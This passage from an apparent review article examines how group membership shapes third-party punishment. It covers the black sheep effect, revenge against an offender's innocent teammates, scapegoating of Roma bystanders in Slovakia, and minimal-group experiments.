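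The deterrence account can also explain the main result from Papua New Guinea. With only two groups, if the victim and the observer belong to the same group, the offender is either an insider to both or an outsider to both. A Wolimbka observer who saw a Ngenika cheat a Wolimbka could reasonably think "that could have been me", and could think the same if the offender was a Wolimbka. Observers who feared for themselves would protect their own clan's victims even if they felt no loyalty to them, so the experiment cannot separate fear from loyalty.

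An experiment with friends and strangers comes closer to separating them. In *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment*, Xiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked Chinese students to imagine that a friend or a stranger had divided 100 yuan with either a friend of the divider or someone the divider didn't know. The students had 50 yuan, and each yuan they spent on punishment took two from the divider. The researchers expected the most punishment when the divider was a friend of both the student and the victim, or a stranger to both, because the divider might then treat the student the same way.

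When the divider kept 90 yuan, the 112 students in the last experiment spent an average of 30 yuan on punishment if a friend of theirs had cheated another friend, and 35 if a stranger had cheated a stranger. The difference between these two amounts was not significant. When only the divider or only the victim was a friend, the averages were 23 and 25 yuan. A simple preference for friends would not produce this pattern, since students punished a friend more for cheating another friend than for cheating a stranger.

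Students' ratings of how threatened they felt accounted for about a third of the effect of matching relations when the split was 90 to 10, and a little under half when it was 60 to 40, although the effect in the second case was much smaller in yuan. This is only moderate support for deterrence. Xiang and colleagues measured threat but did not vary it, and they asked about it just before the students decided on punishment, which may have prompted the students to consider it. The students also felt far more similar to the victim when the relations matched (5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7, against 2.5), so sympathy could explain much of what looks like self-protection. They also had to imagine a real friend cheating someone, and may have misjudged what they would do.

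Punishing on other people's behalf can work as self-defence only if it discourages people from mistreating the punisher. Howard and Krasnow (2017), in *Inferences from Second and Third Party Punishment*, found that it does. Across two studies with 849 people, participants were as reluctant to mistreat someone who had punished on behalf of a third party as someone who had punished on their own behalf. This shows that punishers could benefit, but not that they punish for that reason. *Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* (2026) argues that such punishment is moral rather than self-interested.

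Deterrence also does not easily explain why football fans and party supporters spent points on punishing cooperative outsiders. A player who has just passed 20 points to an insider has given no sign of being dangerous. The supporters might have distrusted all members of a rival group whatever they did, but then the deterrence account is hard to distinguish from ordinary prejudice. They also did not report a stronger wish to reform outsiders, but this is weaker evidence against deterrence, because people can act on an inherited tendency without knowing its function.

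### Punishing in a hurry

Some of the bias may be a quick reaction that people correct when they have time to think. In *Reflexive Intergroup Bias in Third-Party Punishment*, Yudkin, Rothmund and colleagues (2016) ran three online experiments in which participants believed they had seen one player steal almost all of another's money. The thief either supported the same sports team as the participant or a different one, or came from the same country or a different one. Participants could then confiscate some or all of the thief's money.

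In the first experiment, people who decided quickly punished outsiders more than insiders, while those who took longer treated the two about equally. This could simply be because biased people decide faster. So in the other two experiments, the researchers asked half of the participants to keep a seven-character string in mind while they decided. The bias appeared in this group and was nearly absent among the rest.

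However, Schiller and colleagues found a large bias without giving anyone a memory task, so time to think does not always remove the bias. People may still endorse their hostility toward football and party rivals after thinking about it. Everett, Ingbretsen and colleagues (2017), in *Deliberation Erodes Cooperative Behavior*, found that deliberation made people less cooperative, even toward outgroups with which they were competing, so quick reactions are not always the more hostile ones.

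### What biased punishment does to cooperation

Punishment can sustain contributions in a public goods game, but only if contributors can expect to avoid it. In *Discriminatory punishment undermines the enforcement of group cooperation*, Molenmaker, Gross and colleagues (2023) tested whether punishment still works in mixed groups. They put 144 psychology and pedagogy students at Leiden University into groups of four. Half the groups had students from only one subject, and half had two students from each. In every round, members could keep 20 units or contribute them to a common account, which returned 8 units to each member. The groups played 20 rounds with the option to punish and 20 without it.

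Without punishment, members who had money to contribute did so about 63% of the time in both uniform and mixed groups. Punishment raised the rate to 80% in uniform groups but only to 67% in mixed ones. Members of mixed groups punished no less than members of uniform groups, but they punished students of the other subject slightly more often than students of their own (20.2% of the time against 17.7%). This difference was the same whether or not the other student had contributed.

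This bias seems too small to have removed about three-quarters of the benefit of punishment. Members of mixed groups also distinguished less sharply between those who contributed and those who did not, so contributing offered less protection from punishment, and this may have had a larger effect. Players could not see who had punished them, so they could not know whether their subject had played a part. Since Molenmaker and colleagues varied the make-up of the groups and not the bias itself, mixing the groups may have weakened cooperation in other ways too.

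Punishment can also fail because people doubt the punisher's motives. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when third parties earned money by punishing, the people they punished later contributed less to others. They attribute this to profit obscuring the message that someone has broken a norm. Visible group bias might obscure that message too, though their experiments did not test group membership.

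In two further experiments by Molenmaker and colleagues, students could punish members of other groups whose contributions did not affect them. The bias was again small and did not depend on what the other person had contributed, which fits the hostility toward cooperative outsiders that Schiller and colleagues found. In the last experiment, with 179 students, observers judged one group that mixed students of two subjects and two groups with a single subject each. In the mixed group, they punished students of the other subject 40.5% of the time and students of their own 36.7% of the time. In the single-subject groups, the rates were almost identical (39.5% and 39.3%), although observers still spent slightly more on punishing students of the other subject.

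Molenmaker and colleagues conclude that people punish partly to mark the boundary between subgroups and to put their own side ahead. If students simply disliked those from the other subject, they would have shown as much bias between separate groups as within a mixed one. The nearly equal punishment rates also conflict with the results from Papua New Guinea, where observers punished much less on behalf of victims from the other clan. Psychology and pedagogy students belong to the same faculty and have no history of conflict, so they may hardly have seen each other as outsiders until the experiment put them side by side.

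## When offenders from one's own group are punished harder

The football fans and party supporters studied by Schiller and colleagues were more lenient towards defectors from their own side, but people sometimes judge or punish a deviant insider more harshly than an outsider who did the same. This is called the black sheep effect. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Marques, Yzerbyt and Leyens, whose experiments Coull, Yzerbyt and colleagues summarise in *Protecting the Ingroup* (2001). In one experiment, Belgians rated a Belgian or a North African who was likeable, neutral or unlikeable. They rated the unlikeable Belgian lower than the unlikeable North African, but the likeable Belgian higher than the likeable North African. Law students showed the same pattern in response to good and bad speeches attributed to either a law student or a student of French.

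Participants therefore gave insiders more extreme ratings in both directions. In a follow-up experiment, the effect appeared only for traits that helped define the ingroup. On other traits that were just as desirable or undesirable, participants' ratings of the two groups were equally extreme.

### Harsh judgment and costly punishment

Marques and colleagues regarded the effect as a sophisticated form of ingroup favouritism. People can keep a good opinion of the rest of their group by describing an offender as so bad that he hardly counts as a member. Coull and colleagues looked for signs that people put mental effort into this. They had 63 psychology students read about four psychologists while a recording about Andorra played. One of the psychologists interrupted patients and mixed up their records. Students who identified strongly with the profession judged him more harshly than the others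 did, and their performance on a quiz about Andorra suggested that he had also taken up more of their attention. All four psychologists were insiders, however, so the experiment does not show that these students would have been easier on an incompetent outsider.

It is also unclear whether people are trying to protect the group's image among outsiders or among its own members. In a 1998 experiment by Marques and others, participants criticised a deviant insider much more when they were accountable to insiders for their ratings than when they were accountable to outsiders. If they had mainly wanted to look good to outsiders, one would expect the reverse.

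People may call a fellow group member a disgrace but be unwilling to pay to punish them, so only experiments with costly punishment can show whether the harshness extends to behaviour.

### Liking insiders or relying on them

The mere preferences hypothesis predicts leniency toward insiders because people like them better. The norms-focused hypothesis predicts strictness because an insider who takes without giving uses up something the punisher relies on, whereas an outsider who does the same to other outsiders takes nothing from the punisher. The same person may like insiders better and also expect more of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that both leniency and strictness could help hold a group together.

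The norms-focused hypothesis also implies that people who cooperate across group boundaries should punish across them too. In the experiment in *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game* (2026), participants could keep their points or give them to a local group or a global public good. Over 20 periods, they punished members of their own local group and of other local groups at comparable levels. This makes sense if people police whoever they depend on, but it could also mean that participants hardly cared about the local groups.

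In *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) tested whether punishment evolved to maintain group norms or to increase the punisher's own gains from cooperation. Wherever the two explanations made different predictions, participants behaved as the second predicted. This counts against the view that people punish for the good of the group, but less against the narrower claim that they are strict with partners they rely on.

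### Cooperators who punish their own

Shinada, Yamagishi and Ohmura (2004), in *False friends are worse than bitter enemies*, argued that punishing is a form of cooperation, because the punisher pays while everyone in the offender's group benefits if the offender reforms. They therefore expected people who cooperate within their group to punish its cheats hardest.

One study covers the choices of 87 students at Hokkaido University. Each student believed that they were in a group of four from their own faculty and that a second group came from another faculty. A computer actually simulated the seven other players, a deception most economists would not allow. In each round, three members of a group had 200 yen each and decided how much to pass to the next person in a circle. The experimenters doubled the amount passed, so if everyone gave everything, each ended up with 400 yen. The students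 traded for two rounds and then became observers. They saw one trader, either in their own group or in the other, pass on only 50 yen, while the other five gave between 120 and 200. They could pay to reduce any trader's earnings, at the usual rate of three yen removed for each yen paid.

Shinada and colleagues classed the 45 students who gave their full 200 yen in the second round as cooperators. The table shows the average share of a student's punishment spending used against the cheat, with students who spent nothing counted as zero.

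| Students | Cheat in their own group | Cheat in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators (45) | 50.1% | 25.0% |
| Everyone else (42) | 22.0% | 45.1% |

Both differences were statistically significant. They nearly cancel out, so if the researchers had not separated the two kinds of student, they would have found almost no group bias. They had predicted the result for cooperators, but the reversal among the others surprised them.

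The motives also seem to have differed. Students who felt more strongly that the cheat had been unfair, or who would have felt guilty about letting the cheat go, spent a larger share of their punishment on an insider. Neither feeling was significantly related to punishment of an outsider. Shinada and colleagues suspect that students punished outsiders mainly to get ahead of them. In an unpublished follow-up, each yen spent removed only one yen from the target, so punishers could no longer gain on the people they punished. Punishment of outsiders fell greatly, while punishment of insiders changed only slightly. Deductions made just to get ahead count as spite under the material definition, so the less cooperative students would be the more spiteful ones.

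However, the cooperators' pattern could also have arisen if observers cared only about the victim's group. Traders could give only within their own group, so a cheat and the victim always belonged to the same group. When Schiller and colleagues made every victim a member of the observer's group, observers were more lenient toward offenders from their own group.

### Victims who punish

The problem disappears when victims do the punishing, because the victim is then the same whichever group the offender comes from. McLeish and Oxoby (2007), in *Identity, Cooperation, and Punishment*, used such a game with students at the University of Calgary. Two groups of five to seven students first spent half an hour in separate rooms answering 20 questions. One group answered questions from a graduate admissions test, while the other matched animals to their collective nouns, such as "murder" to crows.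 Each group then saw the other's questions. In the main treatment, with 91 students, they also rated the other group's intelligence and other abilities relative to their own, and learned how the other group had rated them. Another 37 students did no ratings.

In each of six rounds, a proposer divided 24 lab dollars, worth 10 Canadian cents each, with a responder. The responder could then spend lab dollars to punish the proposer, who lost 1.5 for each one spent. When students had seen the other group's opinion of them, responders punished 66% of unfair offers (those below half) from insiders and 33% of those from outsiders. Among students who had not seen any opinions, the figures were 50% and 44%.

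An outside opinion therefore seems to make people stricter with one another, perhaps by making them more conscious of their group. But the evidence that it changed how much responders punished insiders was weak (p = 0.10), partly because the comparison treatment had so few students. Surprise could also explain some of the harshness. In the main treatment, proposers offered insiders about 4 lab dollars more than outsiders, so a stingy insider was more disappointing. Delton and Krasnow likewise found that observers punished more when the players' groups had given them reason to expect better treatment.

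The ultimatum game gives the victim a blunter way to punish. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Mendoza, Lane and Amodio (2014) found that responders rejected marginally unfair offers from insiders more often than those from outsiders. In McLeish and Oxoby's statistical model, by contrast, the gap between insiders and outsiders is largest at the worst offers. The model predicts that responders would spend about 5 lab dollars more on punishing an insider who offered nothing than an outsider who did the same, and that the gap would close at an offer of about 9. The form of punishment may explain the difference, since responders who can only accept or reject may turn down a very low offer whoever makes it.

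A more recent ultimatum game had the opposite result. Zhang, Qi and Zhao (2025), in *The influence of social value orientation and group relations on fairness norms*, assigned 46 Chinese students to a red or a blue group and showed them offers of 5, 3 or 1 out of 10 yuan. The students accepted 64.3% of offers from insiders and 57.6% of those from outsiders. At the moderately unfair offer of 3 yuan, students who generally preferred cooperative divisions favoured insiders more than selfish students did. In Hokkaido, cooperators were harder on insiders, so a cooperative character does not by itself make people strict with their own group. The Chinese students may have had no group norms worth protecting, because their groups had been formed only a few minutes earlier.

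### Punishing someone or leaving them

A victim can also stop dealing with the offender. Loustau and colleagues compared the two responses in *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection* (2024). They recruited 1,667 Americans and analysed the answers of 1,259. A player called the decider chose between two lotteries over a dollar. The selfish lottery gave the decider the whole dollar two times out of three and otherwise split it equally, and the fair lottery reversed these odds. A decider could therefore choose the fair lottery and still leave the other player with nothing. Some participants could change the decider's pay by up to 30 cents, and others could ask for a new partner, in both cases at no cost to themselves.

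In the first study, the groups were arbitrary teams named after cats and owls. Participants took an average of 3 cents from outsiders and 1 cent from insiders, but group membership did not significantly affect whether they rejected a partner. The second study grouped people by their views on abortion and added deciders who had no position on it. The only punishment available was to take 30 cents. The table shows how often participants chose each response, averaged over both lotteries and both outcomes.

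| Response | Insider | No position | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punished | 29% | 33% | 42% |
| Rejected as a partner | 44% | 45% | 47% |

In the first row, the gap between outsiders and insiders is 13 percentage points, and the gap between outsiders and people with no position is 9. Most of the bias was therefore harshness toward outsiders, as in Schiller and colleagues' experiment. The bias also did not depend much on whether the decider had committed an offence. Counting both punishment and rejection, participants acted against 12% of outsiders and 4% of insiders who had chosen the fair lottery and split the dollar equally. They acted against 79% of outsiders and 71% of insiders who had chosen the selfish lottery and kept everything.

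Loustau and colleagues suggest that people punish partly to mark group boundaries but choose partners for their own benefit, which depends more on a partner's behavior than on the partner's group. Their design may exaggerate this difference between punishment and partner choice, because anyone who rejected an outsider got another outsider as a replacement and so could not avoid the outgroup.

### What decides the direction

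The victim's identity is the best-tested influence on how harshly observers punish insiders. Bernhard and colleagues varied it in Papua New Guinea and found that it affected punishment more than the offender's clan did. Observers can therefore punish an insider who cheats another insider more than an outsider who cheats an outsider, even if they have no special wish to discipline their own group.

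In studies of ratings, researchers have varied how central a norm is to the group, but the experiments on costly punishment described here all used norms of sharing or cooperation, which are hardly distinctive of any one group. The evidence on certainty of guilt is also limited. Loustau and colleagues cite earlier work in which observers were harder on insiders whose guilt was highly certain, but certainty cannot be enough on its own, because their own participants knew which lottery the decider had chosen and still acted against selfish outsiders more often than against selfish insiders.

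Researchers usually measure how strongly people identify with their group rather than assign it. *Black sheep and expectancy violation* reports an experiment in which White participants played a team game with a Black or White partner. The tendency to judge a poorly performing White partner more harshly was clearest among those who identified strongly with their group. Strong identifiers may differ from other people in many ways, so this does not show that identification caused the harsher judgments. McLeish and Oxoby came closer to manipulating identification when they showed some students the other group's opinion.

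People seem to punish insiders harder even without the prospect of future cooperation. Shinada and colleagues told their observers that the round was the last, and McLeish and Oxoby matched students with a new partner every time. If people punish insiders to protect cooperation, they must do so out of habit, even when it can do no good. A shared future also does not reliably make people stricter toward insiders. In Molenmaker and colleagues' study, members of mixed groups depended on one another for 20 rounds and were still slightly easier on students from their own field of study. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people are stricter toward insiders mainly when punishment is costly, but Schiller and colleagues' participants paid to punish and were still lenient toward insiders.

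The black sheep effect limits but does not refute the claim that people go easy on their own group. Reviews and meta-analyses mostly find leniency, and the experiments by Shinada and colleagues and by McLeish and Oxoby were small and found strictness only among some participants or under some conditions. Strictness can also be part of favouritism, because people may treat insiders better overall and still punish them harder when they fail to reciprocate. The Calgary students who punished stingy insiders belonged to groups whose members made each other better offers. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* also reviews work by Chen and Li, who found that people were 19% more likely to reward an insider than an outsider for good behaviour.

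## Punishing a whole group for what one member did

Group reciprocity means repaying one member of a group for what another member did. It can be friendly, but researchers study it mainly to understand revenge. In Atlanta in 1906, newspapers reported alleged attacks by black men on white women, and white rioters then killed 25 black men. The rioters could take revenge on these men without believing that they had attacked anyone.

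Group reciprocity differs from ordinary punishment because the target has done nothing, and from general dislike of a group because it depends on what another member did first. Researchers can rarely separate these motives in real conflicts. People may attack the offender's relatives to hurt the offender, to show that their own side is strong, or because their neighbours reward them for it.

### Innocent teammates

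In a clean test, one member of a group helps or harms a participant, who then decides the payoff of another member of that group. The test also needs a comparison with how participants treat someone from an uninvolved group, because people who have just been cheated may treat everyone worse.

Hugh-Jones and Leroch ran such a test with 240 people in Hamburg (*Intergroup revenge*). They put participants into colour-coded groups of four, and each group answered quiz questions together over online chat. Participants then played a game in pairs. Each pair shared a fund of 100 units, worth 5 cents each, and each player could take up to 50. The experimenters multiplied whatever remained by 1.5 and split it equally between the two players. Each unit a player took therefore earned that player a net quarter of a unit and cost the partner three-quarters.

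After seeing how much their partner had taken, participants played again with a second partner, who belonged either to the first partner's group or to a neutral group, never to the participant's own. Coloured circles on the screen showed that the second partner was a different person.

The first partner's behaviour had no significant effect on how participants treated someone from the neutral group. For each extra unit the first partner had taken, the amount participants took from that partner's teammate rose by about 0.18 units more than the amount they took from a neutral player. According to the statistical model, participants whose first partner had taken all 50 units took about 5 units more from a teammate than from a neutral player, while those whose first partner had taken nothing took about 4 units less. Participants therefore rewarded teammates for the first partner's restraint about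 as much as they punished them for the first partner's taking. These differences were small, worth around 20 to 25 cents. Because participants also profited from taking, the extra harm does not count as spite.

Hugh-Jones and Leroch also varied how fair the relations between the groups seemed. In each session, one group received a bonus of 100 units per member. This group was chosen at random in 12 sessions and was the winner of the quiz in the other three. They conclude that people repay groups only when one group has an undeserved advantage. The evidence is thin, because only 48 people took part in the sessions where the quiz winners received the bonus. The estimated effect in those sessions was about as large as in the others (0.20 against 0.19), though it was not significant at the usual threshold. *Reciprocity towards groups* (Hugh-Jones and Leroch 2012), an earlier version of the study,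 reports an estimate of −0.11 for the same sessions in its main analysis, which did not adjust for stable differences between participants. In the random-bonus sessions, participants who considered the quiz unfair repaid groups more than twice as strongly as those who considered it fair, but this difference was only marginally significant.

*Humans reciprocate by discriminating against group peers* (Hugh-Jones, Ron and Zultan, 2018) compared group reciprocity with direct retaliation. The 192 participants solved puzzles in teams of four, then played a trust game with someone from another team. The sender received 150 tokens and could pass any number to the responder. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the responder could return any amount.

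Each participant then divided 70 tokens between two other people and received a fixed 30 tokens for doing so. One recipient was always from an uninvolved team. The other was the partner from the trust game in some rounds and the partner's teammate in others. The table shows how many more tokens participants gave this second recipient after the best possible treatment by their partner than after the worst.

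| Participant's role in the trust game | Extra tokens for the partner | Extra tokens for the partner's teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | 17.0 | 9.1 |
| Responder | 20.8 | 1.1 |

For every dollar that an unkind responder lost when the sender divided the tokens, the responder's teammates lost 54 cents. Responders penalised stingy senders but not the senders' teammates. Hugh-Jones and colleagues suggest that people blame the group only for clear, intentional violations of a norm. A responder who keeps everything has betrayed the sender's trust, whereas a sender who passes on little may just be cautious. The estimates are imprecise, and the effect on the responder's teammates was only just significant (z = 2.02), so the difference between the two roles could partly be due to chance. Favouring one recipient over the other also cost participants nothing, so the experiment does not show that they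 would have paid to retaliate against a group.

### Vendettas

In *Pointless vendettas* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009), two groups of four played ten identical rounds. In each round, every player could pay to reduce the earnings of all members of the other group. This brought no material benefit to the player or the player's group, so the first attack was spiteful, but later ones could be spite or revenge.

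Players chose to destroy money 13% of the time. When Abbink and Herrmann added a symbolic reward for doing so, the rate rose to 40%. *Social Identity and Punishment* (Butler, Conzo and Leroch, 2014) reports that the reward was less than what players spent on the attack, so even those who received it lost money. The reward made attacks somewhat cheaper, but may also have made them seem like a legitimate part of the game.

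Abbink and Herrmann attribute the low rate when there was no reward to fear of retaliation. Such fear does not always prevent conflict. In another vendetta experiment, by Bolle, Tan and Zizzo (2010), retaliation led players to the worst possible outcome in 60 to 80% of cases.

The group vendetta game is poor evidence of group reciprocity because each attack hits everyone on the other side. A player who wants revenge on one attacker has to hurt the other three as well, even if they are innocent. The attack is the same whether the player blames them or merely accepts their losses as a side effect.

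### Scapegoating in Slovakia

People may also punish someone unconnected to the offence. *Shifting Punishment on Minorities* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2023) studied this in eastern Slovakia, where the Roma make up about 15% of the population and face discrimination in jobs and housing. The main sample was 337 students from the Slovak majority.

Each student learned about three strangers who had each earned €8 for a piece of work. One, the wrongdoer, could destroy some or all of the earnings of another, the victim, without gaining anything. The third, a bystander, had no part in this. The student had €9 and could destroy the bystander's earnings at a cost of 10 cents per euro, but could do nothing to the wrongdoer in this task. Students made a choice for each amount the wrongdoer might destroy (the strategy method).

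The victim always belonged to the student's own ethnic group. Bauer and colleagues randomly varied whether the wrongdoer and the bystander were Roma or from the majority. To signal ethnicity without identifying anyone, they showed the student 20 photographs for each role and said that the real person was one of the 20.

Overall, 23% of the students punished the bystander. For every additional euro the wrongdoer destroyed, students took an average of 8 cents from a majority bystander and 16 cents from a Roma one, so if the wrongdoer destroyed all €8, the bystander would lose roughly €0.65 or €1.30. When the wrongdoer did no harm, students destroyed almost nothing, whatever the bystander's ethnicity.

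The experiment randomly varied the wrongdoer's ethnicity, and students punished Roma bystanders more than majority bystanders even when the wrongdoer came from the majority. Collective punishment, in which Roma answer for what other Roma do, therefore cannot fully explain the result. The students are also unlikely to have blamed the wrong person, because the instructions made clear who had done the harm, and 99% of the students passed the comprehension test within two attempts.

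Paying to hurt a bystander was spite under the material definition. The extra harm to Roma bystanders comes close to outgroup spite, though it appeared only after someone had hurt a member of the majority. By contrast, the football fans and party supporters studied by Schiller and colleagues punished even outsiders who cooperated. Hostility toward a minority can also spread when people copy their peers, but the Slovak students decided in private.

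Bauer and colleagues offer several explanations that they cannot separate with their data. Anger at the injustice may have weakened the students' self-control, or another person's cruelty may have made their own seem more acceptable. Some students may also have resented a Roma worker ending up with more than a majority worker who had done the same job. That would make ethnic prejudice hard to distinguish from prejudice against poor people. Harming someone cost very little, and fewer people might scapegoat if it cost more.

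The 484 Roma participants also punished bystanders, but not significantly more when the bystander came from the majority. This fits the old idea that people displace aggression onto weaker groups. However, the difference in bias between Roma and majority participants narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053), and all the experimenters came from the majority, which may have affected how the Roma participants behaved.

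### Policing one's own group or fearing a spiral

The threat of collective punishment can be useful even if carrying it out is unjust. In 1996, the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin modelled relations between ethnic groups as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two people from different groups seldom meet again, so someone who cheats an outsider has little to fear from that person. As Butler and colleagues explain, the model has two equilibria in which the groups can still live in peace.

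In the in-group policing equilibrium, people ignore offences by members of the other group because they expect that group to find and punish the offenders itself. In the spiral equilibrium, people hold every member of the other group responsible for one member's offence. People avoid starting private disputes because they expect them to grow into conflicts between the groups.

The prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which mutual cooperation earns each player 5 and mutual defection 3, illustrates the difference. Someone who cheats a cooperative outsider earns 7 instead of 5, a gain of 2 points. Under policing, the offender's group has to penalize only the offender, by more than 2 points. In a spiral, every player, including those who have never cheated anyone, earns 2 points less in each later meeting between the groups. If a selfish person values later payoffs as much as earlier ones,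 the threat of a spiral deters them only if they expect more than one such meeting. The threat is therefore weak where members of the two groups rarely deal with each other.

To police its own members, the offender's group must know who committed the offence and punish an insider for the sake of an outsider. The other group must trust it to do so and not retaliate in the meantime. The victims have no reason to wait if the offender's group shields its members, and that group has less reason to punish anyone if the victims retaliate anyway.

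Laboratory experiments suggest that people have little spontaneous desire to police their own group. In Papua New Guinea, observers punished much less when the victim came from the other clan. Butler and colleagues considered whether people punish insiders more to prevent conflict between groups. They divided 100 students in Rome into arbitrary groups and measured how much observers would pay to impose a small, fixed punishment on an unfair player. Observers would generally pay more to punish outsiders than insiders. However, these experiments involved a single anonymous encounter, so shielding an offender could not start a feud. Groups that face a threat of retaliation may behave differently.

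In the spiral equilibrium, people need to identify only the offender's group, not the individual offender. They must also retaliate for harm done to others, since otherwise a dispute stays between two people. Hugh-Jones and Leroch tested whether people respond to the treatment of others by showing participants how a member of another group had treated someone else, who was sometimes from the participant's own group. Participants did not significantly reciprocate this treatment toward that member's teammates. They may have focused more on their own games, and their groups had existed for less than an hour, so stronger groups could well react differently.

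A spiral is also vulnerable to mistakes. If 1% of meetings produce an apparent offence through a misunderstanding, the chance of at least one in 100 meetings is 63%. Under policing, a mistake harms one person, but in a spiral it can end cooperation between the groups. The threat of a spiral also fails to deter people who do not care what happens to their own group, or who would gain from a conflict.

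### Error, preference or deterrent

People may punish a whole group because they mistakenly assume that its members behave alike. In Hamburg, this assumption was wrong, because the amounts that members of the same group took were not significantly correlated. In some rounds, participants guessed how much their second partner would take and earned more for accurate guesses. Taking these expectations into account reduced the estimated group reciprocity by about a third, but this figure is uncertain because Hugh-Jones and Leroch had to estimate the missing guesses statistically for most rounds.

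Participants in the trust game experiment earned the same 30 tokens however they divided the rest, so expectations about a partner's next move cannot explain the result. This suggests that participants preferred to treat people according to what those people's teammates had done. They might still have inferred from the teammates' behavior that the recipients were bad people who deserved less, which would be a different kind of error.

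Others might call even a genuine urge to repay groups a mistake. In everyday life, retaliating against a group can protect a person's reputation, and people may do the same out of habit in a laboratory, where it achieves nothing. Hugh-Jones and Leroch acknowledge that their results fit both this account and a basic preference for reciprocity.

The experiments with innocent teammates cannot show whether collective punishment deters offences, because they were designed to remove deterrence as a motive. In the trust game experiment, nobody learned how others had divided their tokens until everyone had made all their decisions. People who punish under these conditions are not doing so to prevent future harm, but the urge to punish could still have evolved because punishment once prevented it. Hugh-Jones and colleagues argue that a group whose innocent members suffer for an offence has a reason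 to restrain its offenders. They contrast humans with chimpanzees, which attack strangers whenever it is safe and avoid the land near other communities because of the danger. Fear of group retaliation might have allowed humans to use more of the land between groups. Columbus and colleagues' theory of parochial reciprocity also treats retaliation as a deterrent.

Peace alone would not confirm this argument, because retaliation would be absent both if the threat of it worked and if people did not want to hurt each other. An experiment could test the argument directly by varying whether victims can retaliate against an offender's teammates and whether those teammates can punish the offender first. If collective punishment deters offences, groups exposed to it should commit fewer of them and discipline their own members more.

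## Arbitrary labels, social ties and rivalry as sources of bias

The groups in these experiments range from long-established clans to teams formed less than an hour earlier, which may be why some of the results conflict. Researchers comparing different kinds of group find that a label alone can make people kinder to insiders and harsher toward outsiders who cheat. Living and working together seems to add loyalty to insiders who have been wronged. Competition can even lead people to pay to hurt outsiders who have cooperated.

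### How a label becomes a group

A minimal group is one that an experimenter creates with an arbitrary label, so its members have no contact or shared history. Tajfel, Billig and colleagues reported the classic experiments in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971). In a typical version, participants see pairs of abstract paintings, one by Paul Klee and one by Wassily Kandinsky, and pick the one they prefer. The experimenter then privately tells each participant that they are in the Klee or Kandinsky group, often after assigning them at random. Participants divide money between two other people, knowing only which group each belongs to. They cannot keep any for themselves.

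Tajfel and colleagues found that participants paid little attention to the two recipients' combined total but tried to get more for their own group. Most of all, they tried to put the insider as far ahead of the outsider as possible, even when that meant giving up other advantages. Someone with this aim would rather give an insider 7 points and an outsider 1 than give them 12 and 11. This choice is not spite under the material definition, because the person choosing loses nothing. The preference may also be less common than the early experiments suggested, since Böhm and colleagues found little of it.

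Economists usually change the procedure so that choices affect the chooser's own earnings, and the bias then sometimes disappears. Chen and Li (*Group Identity and Social Preferences*, 2008) cite an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini in which people who shared only a label cooperated no more with insiders than with outsiders. They also cite Eckel and Grossman, who found that simply belonging to a team did not overcome self-interest, but solving problems together made people more cooperative.

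### Giving, rewarding and punishing

Chen and Li studied 562 people, mostly students at the University of Michigan. In the main version, participants joined the Klee or Kandinsky group according to which painter's pictures they preferred. They then had ten minutes to chat online with their own group about who had painted two more pictures, and earned a dollar for each correct answer. Next, they divided tokens between other people. When only one of the two recipients was in their own group, they gave that person more, by 32 to 38% of the total. They then played several two-person games from a set of 24, in which they could help or harm a partner, sometimes at a cost to themselves.

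From these choices, Chen and Li estimated how much weight people put on a partner's payoff. In their model, a person's satisfaction is

*u* = *w* × (partner's payoff) + (1 − *w*) × (own payoff)

where *w* depends on the partner's group and on which of the two is richer. Participants in separate control sessions played the same games without being in any group.

| Partner | *w* when the partner is poorer | *w* when the partner is richer |
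|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.474 | −0.008 |
| Someone in a session without groups | 0.427 | −0.049 |
| Outsider | 0.323 | −0.112 |

A negative weight (*w*) means that people would prefer the partner to have less. But even the largest negative weight, −0.112, is small. Someone with that weight would give up one token only if a richer outsider lost about ten. Punishment usually removes three tokens for each one spent, so envy alone would not make them punish.

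Participants rewarded insiders more often than outsiders for helpful moves, and were 13 percentage points less likely to punish insiders than outsiders for harmful ones. They were responding to moves that had helped or harmed them personally, so these results do not show whether a label makes observers take a victim's side.

Compared with the sessions without groups, the weights fell more for outsiders than they rose for insiders. Expected earnings were significantly lower when people were matched with outsiders, but not significantly higher when they were matched with insiders. This suggests that the labels mainly made people treat outsiders worse. However, people in a session without groups may already see everyone in the room as one of their own, so the control sessions may not be a neutral baseline.

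Chen and Li also removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered. Grouping people by the coloured slips they drew had the same effect as grouping them by their taste in paintings. Without the chat, participants felt about one point less attached to their group on a ten-point scale, but they behaved significantly differently in only one of the 24 games. When Chen and Li removed both the chat and the division of tokens, 56% of participants treated insiders and outsiders differently, compared with 39% in the full version. The difference was only marginally significant, but it may mean that a label's effect fades within an hour.

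In both versions, many participants ignored the groups. Kranton and Sanders (2017) argue in *Groupy versus Non-Groupy Social Preferences* that such individual tendencies may explain group bias better than the groups' history or nature does.

### Expecting favours from insiders

The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi proposed that people favour others with the same label because they expect favours in return. In everyday life, someone who helps a member of their group may later get help from another member, while someone who refuses may lose their good reputation. That is usually worse than missing a chance to take advantage of someone, so people are generous to insiders by default. They may do this even in a laboratory group that will break up within the hour.

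Experimenters can test the theory by changing what the partner knows. In the common-knowledge condition, both players know that they belong to the same group. In the private-knowledge condition, only the participant knows, so the partner has no reason to treat the participant as an insider. If people favour insiders because they expect the same in return, the bias should disappear when knowledge is private, as it did in a 1997 experiment by Jin and Yamagishi. In *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?* (Yamagishi and Mifune, 2008), the results of a dictator game also supported the theory.

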